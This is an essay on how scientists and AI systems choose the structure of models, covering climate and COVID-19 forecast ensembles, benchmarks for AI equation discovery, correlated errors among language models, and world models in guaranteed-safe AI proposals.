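With the newest climate models, the IPCC had to decide how far to trust an ensemble. Climate sensitivities ranged from about 2.1 to 4.7°C in CMIP's fifth phase and from about 1.8 to 5.6°C in its sixth, with a substantial group of models near the top of the new range. The difference came mainly from changes in how the models simulate clouds. Simply averaging the new models would have given considerably higher projections of warming than before.

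For its main projections of global temperature, the IPCC's 2021 report combined model results with observed warming and a separate assessment of climate sensitivity, rather than using the average of the models. The report estimated climate sensitivity from several kinds of evidence, including warming since the nineteenth century, climates of the distant past and studies of individual processes such as cloud formation. Its best estimate was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

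Lehner and colleagues show how one part of such a correction can work. They gave each model a weight of

w = 1 / (x_obs + |x_m − x_obs|)

where x_obs is the observed warming trend from 1981 to 2014 and x_m is the model's trend for the same years. A model that warmed twice as fast as the real world gets half the weight of a model with the correct trend. The period matters because air pollution, which cools the planet, stayed roughly constant worldwide after the 1970s, so the warming since then mainly reflects greenhouse gases. Among the newer models, the correlation between recent warming and warming over the whole century was 0.79. Weighting reduced the spread and brought the two generations of models closer together, but Lehner and colleagues say that it remains unclear how strongly to penalise a model for a wrong trend.

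Some of the jump in sensitivity between the fifth and sixth phases came from which families of related models had supplied more models. Kuma found that weighting by code or family reduces the difference between the two phases.

Zeke Hausfather and colleagues named the episode in a 2022 commentary, *Climate simulations: recognize the 'hot model' problem*. They warned that other researchers were still averaging all the new models in studies of the effects of climate change. Among other things, they suggested asking what happens at a given level of global warming, such as 2°C, instead of in a given year. Results from Lehner and colleagues support this for global rainfall, for which the uncertainty at the same level of warming was almost identical in the two generations of models. For temperature over the British Isles, however, the newer models still differed slightly more from one another than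 the older ones did.

More recent evidence counts against models at the other end of the range, those with low climate sensitivity. Satellites have measured a growing gap between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it emits. *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint for low climate sensitivity models* (Myhre et al., 2025) reported that low-sensitivity models failed to reproduce this trend between 2001 and 2023. In both cases, scientists needed evidence from outside the ensemble to find the problem, because the spread among the models could not show which end was wrong.

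### An epidemic simulation with 940 inputs

Epidemiologists faced a similar problem in 2020, with far less time. The British government relied partly on CovidSim, a simulation from Imperial College London that follows individual people as they infect others at home, at work and at school. In *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, Wouter Edeling and colleagues (2021) tested how CovidSim's predictions respond to changes in its parameters.

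CovidSim has 940 parameters, too many to run every combination of values. Edeling and colleagues first narrowed the list to the parameters that might matter, then used a method that devotes more runs to those found to affect the result. They found that the output was most sensitive to 19 parameters. The most influential included the time between infection and becoming infectious, the delay before people with symptoms isolated, and how far social distancing reduced contacts. The simulation magnified the uncertainty in its inputs by up to 300%, so a single run with the best available values would have made the result look much more precise than it was.

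Edeling and colleagues varied the model's parameters and found that its predictions were still substantially biased compared with the recorded deaths. They concluded that parametric uncertainty was only part of the problem, and that researchers also had to examine the model's structure and the policy scenarios it used. Errors in structure and errors in scenarios are hard to tell apart after the fact. If a simulation assumes that schools close on one date and the government closes them on another, its predictions can be wrong even if its equations are right. If it leaves out a place where the disease spreads, such as hospitals, adjusting the parameters for homes and workplaces can reproduce the total number of deaths but not their timing or the ages of the people who die.

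The study still had a practical use. Nobody could have measured all 940 parameters during a pandemic, but a health agency could have concentrated on the most influential ones.

### Weekly forecasts from dozens of teams

From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly predictions from more than 90 research groups and combined them into a multi-model ensemble. Some teams simulated how the disease spreads, while others extrapolated from recent data with statistical or machine-learning models. Teams had to submit probabilities before the outcome was known, so their forecasts could be scored fairly.

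The Hub's main score rewards intervals that are narrow and contain the outcome. For a 95% interval from l to u and an outcome y, the score is

(u − l) + 40 × (the distance by which y falls outside the interval)

and lower is better. If a team predicts between 80 and 120 deaths and 100 people die, the score is 40. A more cautious team that predicts between 60 and 140 gets 80. If 130 people die, the first team's score rises to 440 and the cautious team's stays at 80. The full measure, called the weighted interval score, combines several intervals of different widths with the error of the central prediction.

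In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, Estee Cramer and colleagues (2022) found that, for deaths up to October 2021, the combined forecast was the most consistently accurate. Of the 27 individual models that had submitted regularly, about two-thirds did better than a simple baseline forecast that next week would resemble this week. The accuracy of individual models varied greatly between places and periods, so a model that had done well in one wave was not a safe choice for the next. Errors were three to five times larger for forecasts 20 weeks ahead than for forecasts one week ahead.

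For most of this period the Hub combined forecasts by taking the median at each probability level. For example, if three teams give intervals of 80–120, 90–130 and 190–250 deaths, the combined interval is 90–130. The median protects users from one team's programming error, which matters when dozens of groups submit forecasts every week. But it also removes the third team's warning, even if only that team has noticed a new wave. Bayesian model averaging with equal weights would have left a third of the probability near 190–250.

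*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez et al., 2024) examined about 9.7 million forecasts of new cases from 24 teams. Ensembles did better than other approaches, but forecasts were generally worst when cases were rising or falling quickly. The 95% intervals contained the actual number of cases less than half the time during the growth of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, when hospitals most needed warning.

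Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because people usually die weeks after testing positive, so case reports already contain much of the information needed to forecast deaths. Reported cases have no equally good early signal. All the teams also used much the same data, so a new variant that had barely appeared in those data could mislead most of them at once.

Influenza forecasts show a similar pattern. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, Sarabeth Mathis and colleagues (2024) assessed predictions of hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead. Only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season, but 12 of 18 did in the second. The ensemble was the second most accurate model in the first season and the fifth most accurate in the second. Its 95% intervals were less reliable for forecasts further ahead, and it too had difficulty when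 admissions changed rapidly.

Individual models sometimes forecast better than the ensemble, but a health department could have benefited only if it had known in advance which ones would. Combining models is a good policy when there is no reliable way to choose among them. It has also made the hubs' ensembles a demanding standard for newer methods, including forecasting models written by AI systems.

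### Counting the tests

Eighteen months of weekly forecasts for 50 states provide almost 4,000 outcomes for each forecast horizon. That is enough to check whether 95% intervals contain about 95% of outcomes and whether the ensemble's advantage is more than luck. The number of independent tests is much smaller, because a new variant reaches most states within a few weeks. The record contains only a handful of cases that show how ensembles perform when a new variant arrives.

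A projection for the 2090s has one outcome, which nobody will see for decades. Even then, scientists will be able to test it only for the emissions that actually occurred. Some older projections can already be checked. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) examined 17 projections of global temperature from models published between 1970 and 2007. Fourteen were consistent with observations after adjustment for differences between the assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. This is good evidence that the basic physics is right. It is weaker evidence that the models are right about regional rainfall, or about a mechanism that would matter only in a much warmer world.

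Short forecasts can sometimes test part of a long one. In *Using numerical weather prediction to assess climate models* (2007), Mark Rodwell and Tim Palmer tested the low entrainment values that had produced very high climate sensitivities in the volunteers' simulations. They started a weather model from the observed state of the atmosphere and looked at its errors over the first few hours. With low entrainment, the simulated processes were badly out of balance, which gave a reason to distrust the high sensitivities that averages over many years had not ruled out. The test works for clouds because they respond within hours, but it provides almost no information about whether a model correctly represents the deep ocean and the ice sheets, which respond over centuries.

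## Tests of AI systems that choose model structure

People chose the structures of nearly all the climate and epidemic models in these ensembles. AI systems can now propose structures too, and researchers have begun to test how good those structures are.

Most of these systems work in a loop. The system proposes an equation or a program, and numerical software fits the parameters to the data and scores the predictions. The system then identifies where the fitted model is wrong and proposes a revision. In Gelman's study of income and voting, a person did that last step by looking at graphs.

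### Searching among listed pieces

Researchers automated parts of this loop long before language models could write code. One method is sparse regression, and a widely used version is SINDy, which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz published in 2016. The analyst lists candidate terms, such as x, x² and x³, and the software fits the measured rate of change as a weighted sum of all of them. It then deletes the terms with small weights and refits the rest until no more drop out, leaving the terms that make up the model's structure.

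The method works well if the true law is a sum of a few listed terms and the data contain little noise. The friction curve in O'Hagan's machine, 0.65x/(1 + x/20), is not a finite sum of powers of x. A fitted sum of powers could therefore match the curve closely within the range of the data but be inaccurate outside that range.

Symbolic regression searches more widely. Its oldest form, genetic programming, starts with a population of random formulas, keeps the ones that predict best, makes random changes to them and swaps parts between them. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson used this approach to recover laws of motion from recordings of swinging pendulums. The analyst still chooses the operations a formula may contain.

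The Automatic Statistician, a system from 2013, builds models of time series by adding and multiplying simple Gaussian process covariance functions. For example, multiplying a yearly cycle by a linear trend gives seasonal swings that grow over time, like those in monthly counts of airline passengers. Li, Fox and Goodman (2024), in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, point out that experts had to define the simple functions and the rules for combining them. The experts also favoured models that were easy to combine over those best suited to a problem.

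### One loop from start to finish

Li and colleagues replaced the list of pieces with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, a language model that can write a statistical model as a program in an ordinary programming language. This means nobody has to list the possible structures in advance. They used one prompt to have the language model write programs and another to have it criticise the fitted ones.

One of their tests used simulated populations of rabbits, b, and cats, c. The standard equations for such a system, the Lotka–Volterra model, are

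db/dt = αb − βbc

dc/dt = −γc + δbc

Rabbits multiply at the rate α and cats eat them. Cats die at the rate γ and multiply by eating rabbits. To generate the data, Li and colleagues changed the cats' reproduction term to δbc^0.95, so that each cat gains slightly less from the rabbits when there are many cats. They did not tell the language model about this change.

The loop began with the standard model. Software adjusted the four parameters to fit the data, but the fit was poor. In the data, the swings in the two populations became smaller over time, whereas the cycles of the standard model repeat at the same size for ever, whatever its parameters. The misfit was therefore structural. The language model received the code of the standard model, its predictions and a plot of the data, and proposed revisions such as

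db/dt = αb(1 − b/κ) − βbc/(1 + ψb)

dc/dt = −γc + δbc − εc²

Here κ is the number of rabbits the land can support, ψ limits how many rabbits a cat can eat, and ε slows the growth of a crowded cat population. Software then fitted the parameters of the new equations, and the loop started again. The resulting equations reproduced the shrinking swings and predicted well beyond the period used for fitting.

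None of the three additions is the change that Li and colleagues had made. The ε term has a similar effect, since it also holds back the cats when they are numerous. But if all the cats were removed, the rabbits would multiply without limit in the true process and level off at κ in the revised model. The language model had added standard corrections from ecology textbooks. These improved the forecasts, but accurate forecasts did not guarantee that the model would correctly predict the effect of an intervention.

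### When knowledge of the subject misleads

Li and colleagues also compared the system with programs written by human experts. They used four real data sets, a simulated version of each, and the simulated version with every label removed. They scored the programs with the leave-one-out score that stacking also uses, in which higher is better. The language model's programs did about as well as the experts' in 9 of the 12 comparisons.

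The system failed on counts of peregrine falcons in the French Jura from 1964 to 2003, which fell at first and then recovered. Told that the data described a population, the language model proposed logistic growth:

P(t) = K / (1 + ((K − P₀)/P₀) e^(−rt))

When the growth rate r is positive, this curve rises if the starting population P₀ is below the limit K and falls if P₀ is above K. No parameter values make it both rise and fall. The program scored −173, and the expert's scored −142.

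In the simulated version, removing the labels raised the language model's score from −179 to −136, close to the expert's −130. Without the word "population" to suggest logistic growth, the language model chose a fourth-degree polynomial, which can fall and then rise. But such a polynomial is no use for forecasting, because it soon climbs without limit or drops below zero. An ecologist might have asked what was harming the birds and considered the pesticides that governments restricted in the 1970s.

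The language model did better with labels on a data set of deaths after heart surgery on babies in 12 hospitals. Given the labels, it treated the hospitals' death rates as related quantities and did as well as the expert. When the labels were removed, it fitted a curve through the numbers instead, and its score on the simulated data fell from −38 to −64.

### A language model for the structure, numerical methods for the numbers

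*G-Sim* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2025) makes the division between structure and parameters explicit. A language model reads a description of a system and writes the simulator's modules and the links between them. Separate software then fits the parameters, either by an evolutionary search for the best setting or by simulation-based inference, which gives a posterior. The language model then receives a summary of the remaining errors and revises the structure.

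G-Sim was tested on simulations of an epidemic, a supply chain and a hospital with limited beds. The table gives the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the system's next state, averaged over five runs. Lower is better.

| Method | Epidemic | Supply chain | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINDy | 23.9 | 18.2 | 199 |
| Genetic programming | 63.6 | 30.7 | 231 |
| Transformer (a neural network) | 3.30 | 2.29 | 199 |
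| First proposed structure, numbers not fitted | 1.17 | 2.63 | 102 |
| First proposed structure, numbers fitted | 0.47 | 9.89 | 103 |
| Full loop, evolutionary search | 0.41 | 1.55 | 101 |
| Full loop, simulation-based inference | 0.35 | 1.22 | 5.24 |

In two of the three tasks, the language model's first draft did better than every purely data-driven method, even before software had fitted its parameters. This supports the view that choosing a suitable structure matters more than fitting parameters. In the hospital task, however, revising the structure made almost no difference with evolutionary search, while switching to simulation-based inference cut the error to about a twentieth. The comparison does not show whether the simulation-based inference runs also ended with better structures, but it suggests that fitting is not always routine. The supply-chain results varied so much between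 runs that small differences there mean little.

G-Sim's epidemic simulator also predicted the effect of lockdowns that were absent from its data. Holt and colleagues multiplied its infection rate by a number between 0.05 and 0.3 during the lockdown, and the predicted infections followed the true ones. They could do this because the simulator's structure contained an infection rate they could change, which a neural network trained on case counts does not have.

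However, all three systems were variations on textbook examples, and the language model received a description of each in words. The tests therefore measure how well it can recall and adapt a known structure. Holt and colleagues also caution that the posterior from simulation-based inference covers uncertainty about the parameters of one proposed structure, but not about the structure itself.

### Recalling a law and discovering one

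Language models are trained on the standard equations of science, so a test that uses those equations unchanged cannot distinguish discovery from memory. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) tries to avoid this with 239 problems, of which 111 are known laws in an unfamiliar form. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the designers create these by solving a law for one of its input variables. For example, Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², might become r = √(Gm₁m₂/F). The other 128 problems combine known terms with invented ones. The best method in 2025 found the right equation in 31% of cases.

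A language model could still solve the first kind of problem by recalling the original law and rearranging it. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) therefore alters the operations or exponents in 12 laws of physics, so that gravity, for instance, might weaken with a different power of distance. This gives 108 laws that appear in no textbook. Each law is tested in three settings (alone, in a simple system and in a complex system), which makes 324 tasks. The AI system chooses experiments, sees the results and submits a formula. An answer counts as correct if the form of the equation is right, whatever its constants, so the score measures only structure.

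The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The columns show whether the law appeared alone or in a complex system, and how much Zheng and colleagues had changed it.

| Model | Alone, small change | Alone, large change | Complex system, small change | Complex system, large change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.3 | 87.5 | 72.9 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5 | 69.4 | 62.5 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.2 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 2.8 |
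| GPT-4.1 | 16.7 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 0.7 |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones are much stronger. The differences between columns are more informative than the scores, since even the best model got less than half as many right when the law was heavily altered and embedded in a complex system.

When Zheng and colleagues added a very small amount of random noise to the measurements given to GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, its accuracy in finding the right formula fell by 12–16%. With more noise, it found the right formula even less often, but its prediction errors hardly grew, which means the wrong formulas fitted nearly as well as the right ones.

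The other result is that letting the models run code, which they could use to fit formulas, helped the weak models but lowered the scores of some stronger ones. The weak models struggled with arithmetic, and the tool raised GPT-4.1's average from 5.8% to 18.9%. But Gemini 2.5 Flash's average fell from 50.6% to 40.9%, and GPT-5's fell from 75.9% to 73.3%. GPT-5-mini used about two-thirds of its code to fit functions. Zheng and colleagues suspect that easy fitting led the stronger models to settle on a good-enough formula and stop looking for others, though they call their evidence only suggestive.

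NewtonBench also gives the AI system much of the structure. The system is told which variables matter, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out, and in the simple and complex systems it receives every equation except the one it has to find. The Chicken Creek modellers had no such help, and their main mistake was to leave out a process. *PhysGym* lets researchers vary how much information an AI system has about a problem at the start and see how far its success depends on that information.

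### Harder tests in 2026

Some of the newest benchmarks no longer specify what the AI system should look for. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) places the system in simulated rooms with movable objects. One room follows ordinary physics, and the others have an altered physical law. The system has to detect that something is unusual, identify what has changed and gather evidence for it. The ordinary room is a control, because any hidden law reported there is a false positive. In the other rooms, a system could name the right law by guessing, so a correct answer is more convincing if the system's own observations support it.

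*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) introduces SciLaws-Bench, a benchmark that combines real scientific problems with altered ones. In the altered problems, the designers add something plausible to a published formula. For example, they might take a law for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake and add a term for the energy that rock absorbs over distance. The AI systems struggled to find laws that both fitted the data and were scientifically valid. They also did not consistently pick the best law from the candidates they had generated.

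*EurekaBench* (2026) scores proposed mechanisms on how accurately they predict and on what a person could learn from them. Its cases include turbulence in fusion reactors and the flow of ice shelves. The AI systems concentrated on predictive accuracy. The best of them either came close to human scientists on that measure or surpassed them; the paper's abstract and one of its captions differ on which. The AI systems scored well below humans on scientific insight. How to score insight is debatable, but the gap fits the rabbits-and-cats example, in which a model predicted well for partly the wrong reasons.

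Choosing a model structure also involves designing experiments, since the right data can resolve uncertainty that better modeling cannot. *BoxingGym* (2025) provides ten simulated environments, including some based on psychology experiments, in which an AI system chooses what to measure. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the system runs up to ten experiments and is scored on its predictions, on how informative its experiments were, and on whether its explanation helps a novice. *BoxingGym* found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did poorly at both designing experiments and finding models.

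The measure of informativeness counts only what an experiment reveals about the parameters of the true model, and that information does not always distinguish one structure from another. In the toxin example, if the straight line is correct, an animal tested at 100 units gives almost seven times as much information about the slope as one tested at 20 units. But only the test at 20 units could reveal a threshold, and an AI system that chose it for that reason would get a lower score for its experiments.

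An AI system can also score poorly because the data do not contain the answer. When a loop of proposing and fitting models stops improving, either this is the cause or the proposals are poor. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) observes that well-known AI systems for science, such as Google's AI co-scientist, do not appear to test which. Its own testbed keeps one law fixed and changes only how the system can observe it, so that the law can be identified in one setting but not in another. When the answer is absent, as with the toxin's repair mechanism in the high-dose data, a good system would recognise this and ask for different data.

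AI systems have done better than people at choosing a model's structure in at least one field. Developers of AI models use formulas called scaling laws to predict how a model's performance will change with its size and the amount of training data. *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?* describes an AI agent that searched for the form of the formula and its parameters together. On every task, its formulas extrapolated more accurately than the established formulas devised by people. This setting is favourable because researchers can check an extrapolation by training a larger model.

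### Forecasting software from Google

When researchers can score each candidate structure automatically, an AI system can try far more of them than a person can. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). A language model rewrites a program to raise its score, and a search algorithm selects which versions to develop further. Researchers can also supply ideas from scientific papers or ask the system to combine two existing methods.

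One test of ERA was forecasting American COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season, with the forecast hub's ensemble as the benchmark. For each period, ERA chose a model by its performance over the previous six weeks. Its forecasts had an average weighted interval score of 26, compared with 29 for the ensemble (lower is better). ERA also rewrote the methods of eight of the hub's teams from short public descriptions, and six of its versions did better than the originals.

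The comparison gave ERA one unfair advantage. Hospitals often correct their figures for weeks after first reporting them. The hub's teams had to use the first reports, whereas ERA made its forecasts afterwards with the corrected figures. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, grouped the forecasts by how much the most recent figure was later corrected. A relative error below 1 means that ERA did better than the ensemble.

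| Later change in the latest figure | Share of forecasts | ERA's error relative to the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

ERA and the ensemble did equally well where the first reports were accurate. The nine forecasts with the largest corrections, out of 1,430, accounted for a fifth of ERA's total advantage. Bracher and Funk concluded that the leaked corrections explained virtually all of the reported 11% improvement. They still considered it impressive that an automated system had matched the ensemble.

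Martinson and colleagues (2026) later avoided this problem in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* by submitting forecasts from a revised system in real time during the 2025–26 season. The system wrote various models for COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which were combined into an ensemble. This ensemble matched or outperformed the hubs' own ensembles, and Bracher and Funk report that it topped the leaderboard for all three diseases. Relative performance can change markedly from season to season, so results from one season are not conclusive. But they are strong evidence that AI systems can choose useful structures for short-term forecasts, which can be scored against new outcomes every week.

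### Research questions without an automatic score

Many structural choices have no such score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on the central questions of two machine learning papers. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers, and the papers' authors judged the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from what a model expects. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its use of the language model, and further credit for experiments.

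The agents did all the engineering, including reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Humans helped only with logistics, such as a bug in the software that controlled the agents. The agents' early hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents had the most trouble when a first idea failed. They dismissed promising hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches in its first 14 hours, gave up on all of them and spent the remaining days documenting a negative result. It concluded that no such method could work, which a human co-author called "a huge leap".

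An AI reviewer read the agents' drafts over 15 rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they never started again with a new approach. The reviews showed that something was wrong but not what to try next. Posterior predictive checks have the same limitation.

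Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The agents were also required to produce a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up a failure. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different control software, and nearly all the same failures recurred. They had not yet tested the strongest models of mid-2026, and they disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgment, or had become stuck on their first conclusions.

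### Many AI analysts with the same data

One AI system may choose a poor structure, so one response is to ask many. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), an automated counterpart of the red-card study, Martin Bertran, Riccardo Fogliato and Steven Wu gave AI analysts the same data and hypothesis but varied the language model and the outlook that the prompt told it to adopt. The estimates differed widely, and the analysts often disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis. Changing the language model or the assigned outlook shifted the results, even after an AI auditor had removed the flawed analyses.

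AI analysts therefore make it easy to find out how much a conclusion depends on structural choices. But as with other ensembles, the spread of their estimates cannot reveal an error that all the estimates share.

### Whether separately built models fail separately

Software engineers faced this question in the 1980s, when some proposed making critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program and combining the outputs by vote. This works best if the programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

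Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million test cases. Each program was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation the year before. Some cases are harder than others, so programmers who never communicate will still tend to fail on the same ones. Let q(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on case x. The probability that two separately written programs both fail on a random case is then

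E[q(X)²] = (E[q(X)])² + Var(q(X))

The first term is the answer under independence. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if all cases are equally hard.

The same reasoning applies to AI systems that write world models. Suppose that ten systems each model a plant and that each one overlooks an obvious hazard 10% of the time and an obscure hazard 90% of the time. If a quarter of all hazards are obscure, a system overlooks 30% of hazards on average. Under independence, the chance that all ten overlook the same hazard would be 0.3¹⁰, or about 1 in 170,000. The actual chance is

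0.25 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.75 × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.087

or about 1 in 11. This calculation assumes that the systems have nothing in common except the difficulty of the problem. In reality, their developers train them on much of the same text and with similar methods.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than 350 language models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the errors of the larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them.

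Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Accurate models agree often simply because they are right, so the study used a measure that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. If two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly, they should agree on about 81% of the questions by chance. If they agree on 88%, κ is about 0.36. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities increased. They also found that language models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. This is a concern for any loop where one language model proposes structures and another criticises them.

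Both studies mainly used questions with fixed answers, so their results do not give the correlation ρ that determines how much averaging helps. Models written as programs might differ more, because there are many ways to write a simulator. The success of Google's real-time ensemble suggests that a single AI system can generate models different enough to be worth combining. But weekly forecasts mainly test how well models process recent data, and they rarely depend on a mechanism that has not yet taken effect.

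No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether world models built by different AI systems leave out the same mechanisms. The altered problems in SciLaws-Bench could provide some of the evidence, because the designers know what they added to each formula. If every AI system recovered the published part and missed the added term, an average of their formulas would lack that term too.

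A fuller test would resemble the Chicken Creek comparison. Several AI systems would receive the same records of a real site and write their models separately, and the organisers would count how often a process missing from one model was also missing from the others. They would need a site with unpublished results, since the systems' training data may well include accounts of the gullies at Chicken Creek.

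## Who supplies the structure in guaranteed-safe AI proposals

A safety proof cannot reveal a mechanism that every modeller, human or AI, has overlooked. Anyone designing a guaranteed-safe AI system therefore has to decide who will propose the structure of the world model and who will check it. Researchers have given their answers in papers, programme plans and public arguments, which show what the designers assume but not whether their approaches work.

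### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues sort world models into levels from 0 to 5, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked. Their descriptions imply the following division of labour:

| Level | World model | Who proposes the structure | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data and code | Nobody explicitly | Nobody |
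| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The training process | Tests of its predictions |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models | A learning algorithm | A comparison with models made by people |
| 3 | One or more causal models | People or AI systems | Human experts, who audit the whole model |
| 4 | A model consistent with the laws of physics | People or AI systems | A formal proof |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Nobody | A formal proof |

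At level 2, people check whether the learner gives enough probability to models they already have, such as those in the scientific literature. Suppose toxicologists had published only the straight-line and threshold models for the toxin. A learner could pass the check by giving both enough probability, and the check wouldn't reveal whether it had considered the repair mechanism.

If a language model writes a world model as a program, Dalrymple and colleagues place the result at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. The ranking therefore depends more on the audit than on who wrote the model. But auditors can miss errors they don't know to look for. Most of the Chicken Creek hydrologists would probably have approved each other's models before their site visit without noticing the missing crust.

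Level 4 replaces the experts' opinion with a proof that the model is a "sound abstraction" of physics, meaning that anything the laws of physics allow is also possible in the simpler model. For example, a model that records only whether the water in a tank is above or below 90 degrees is sound if it allows the water to cross that line whenever the real water could. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to require an immense amount of computation, and suggest building such models in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. Someone still has to describe the particular site, because details such as whether there is a river next to the pump room can't be derived from the laws of physics.

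Engineers can write the whole model by hand when they know or control the environment, as they do for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt this will be possible for systems that interact directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, and expect machine learning to produce those models. Machines would therefore propose the structure in the settings people understand least.

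One system can combine several levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. Worden argues in *AI and World Models* (2026) that the looser model matters just as much, because AI systems can cause harm through society as well as through physical events. A guardrail that covers only physics would miss the harm caused through society.

### A learner that proposes its own theories

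Scientist AI, the non-agentic predictor that grew out of Bengio's work on guardrails, would leave most of the proposing to a machine. One component generates causal theories to explain the data. The other, called the inference machine, answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions according to their posterior probabilities. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the prior probability of a theory T depends on its length:

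p(T) ∝ 2^(−L(T))

where L(T) is the number of bits needed to write the theory in some chosen language. There is no limit on length, so every theory that the language can express has a prior above zero. In principle, this removes the difficulty that defeated the theorems about harm, which fail if the true theory has no prior probability.

The choice of language can still decide the answer. In the toxin example, only the prior can separate the straight line from the repair mechanism. If the repair mechanism takes 20 more bits to describe, the line is about a million times as probable. At a dose of 1/300 of a unit, the average of the two predictions is then almost exactly the line's 10 cases per million. If the language already has a short term for repair processes, the mechanism might take only three more bits. The line would then be eight times as probable, and the average would be 12.2 cases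 per million. Bengio and his co-authors call the choice of language an important question and leave open whether the Bayesian approach is neutral enough about which theories to consider.

The learner also has to find the theories. Researchers have tried these methods only on field-specific theories that are short enough for a neural network much smaller than today's leading AI systems to generate. If the network never generates a theory that includes the repair mechanism, that theory has no influence on the predictions, however high its prior probability. The omission can then carry over to the inference machine, which could in principle learn entirely from data simulated using the generated theories.

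People could audit the system by asking it to justify its answers in more and more detail, as scientists do when they review each other's work. This could expose a bad argument for the straight line, but it would reveal a missing theory only if someone thought to ask about it.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA, the British research agency, has funded the largest attempt described here to turn these ideas into working tools. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the programme's first plan. AI "copilots" would help develop the mathematical models under the supervision of experts in each field, and teams of people would audit the results. A specialised machine-learning track would train AI systems to extract measurements from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, find models in scientific papers, and conjecture models from data alone. Dalrymple placed this work at levels 2 to 4.

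He wanted people to design a general language rather than write a fixed list of the kinds of thing in the world. Experts and AI systems would use this language to describe whatever a task required, much as differential equations can describe both a pendulum and an epidemic. The language's designers would still influence the structure, by making some models easier to write than others.

The plan also avoided much structural uncertainty through its choice of applications. Dalrymple preferred problems that were "known in principle", meaning that scientists broadly agreed on how the system worked and could measure it in enough detail. The difficulty should be more like "there's just a lot of moving parts". An electricity grid fits this description well, unlike the toxin at low doses.

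An electricity grid is a sensible first demonstration, but success there would be weak evidence about problems whose mechanisms are in dispute. Dalrymple's list of possible applications also included epidemics and climate, where models with different structures have disagreed substantially. He also wanted to connect models across fields, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change electricity demand in a grid model. Experts who understand both fields well might still be unsure how they connect. In a footnote, he warned that the structure of even a fully transparent model, such as a model of crime, can contain biases that are hard to notice.

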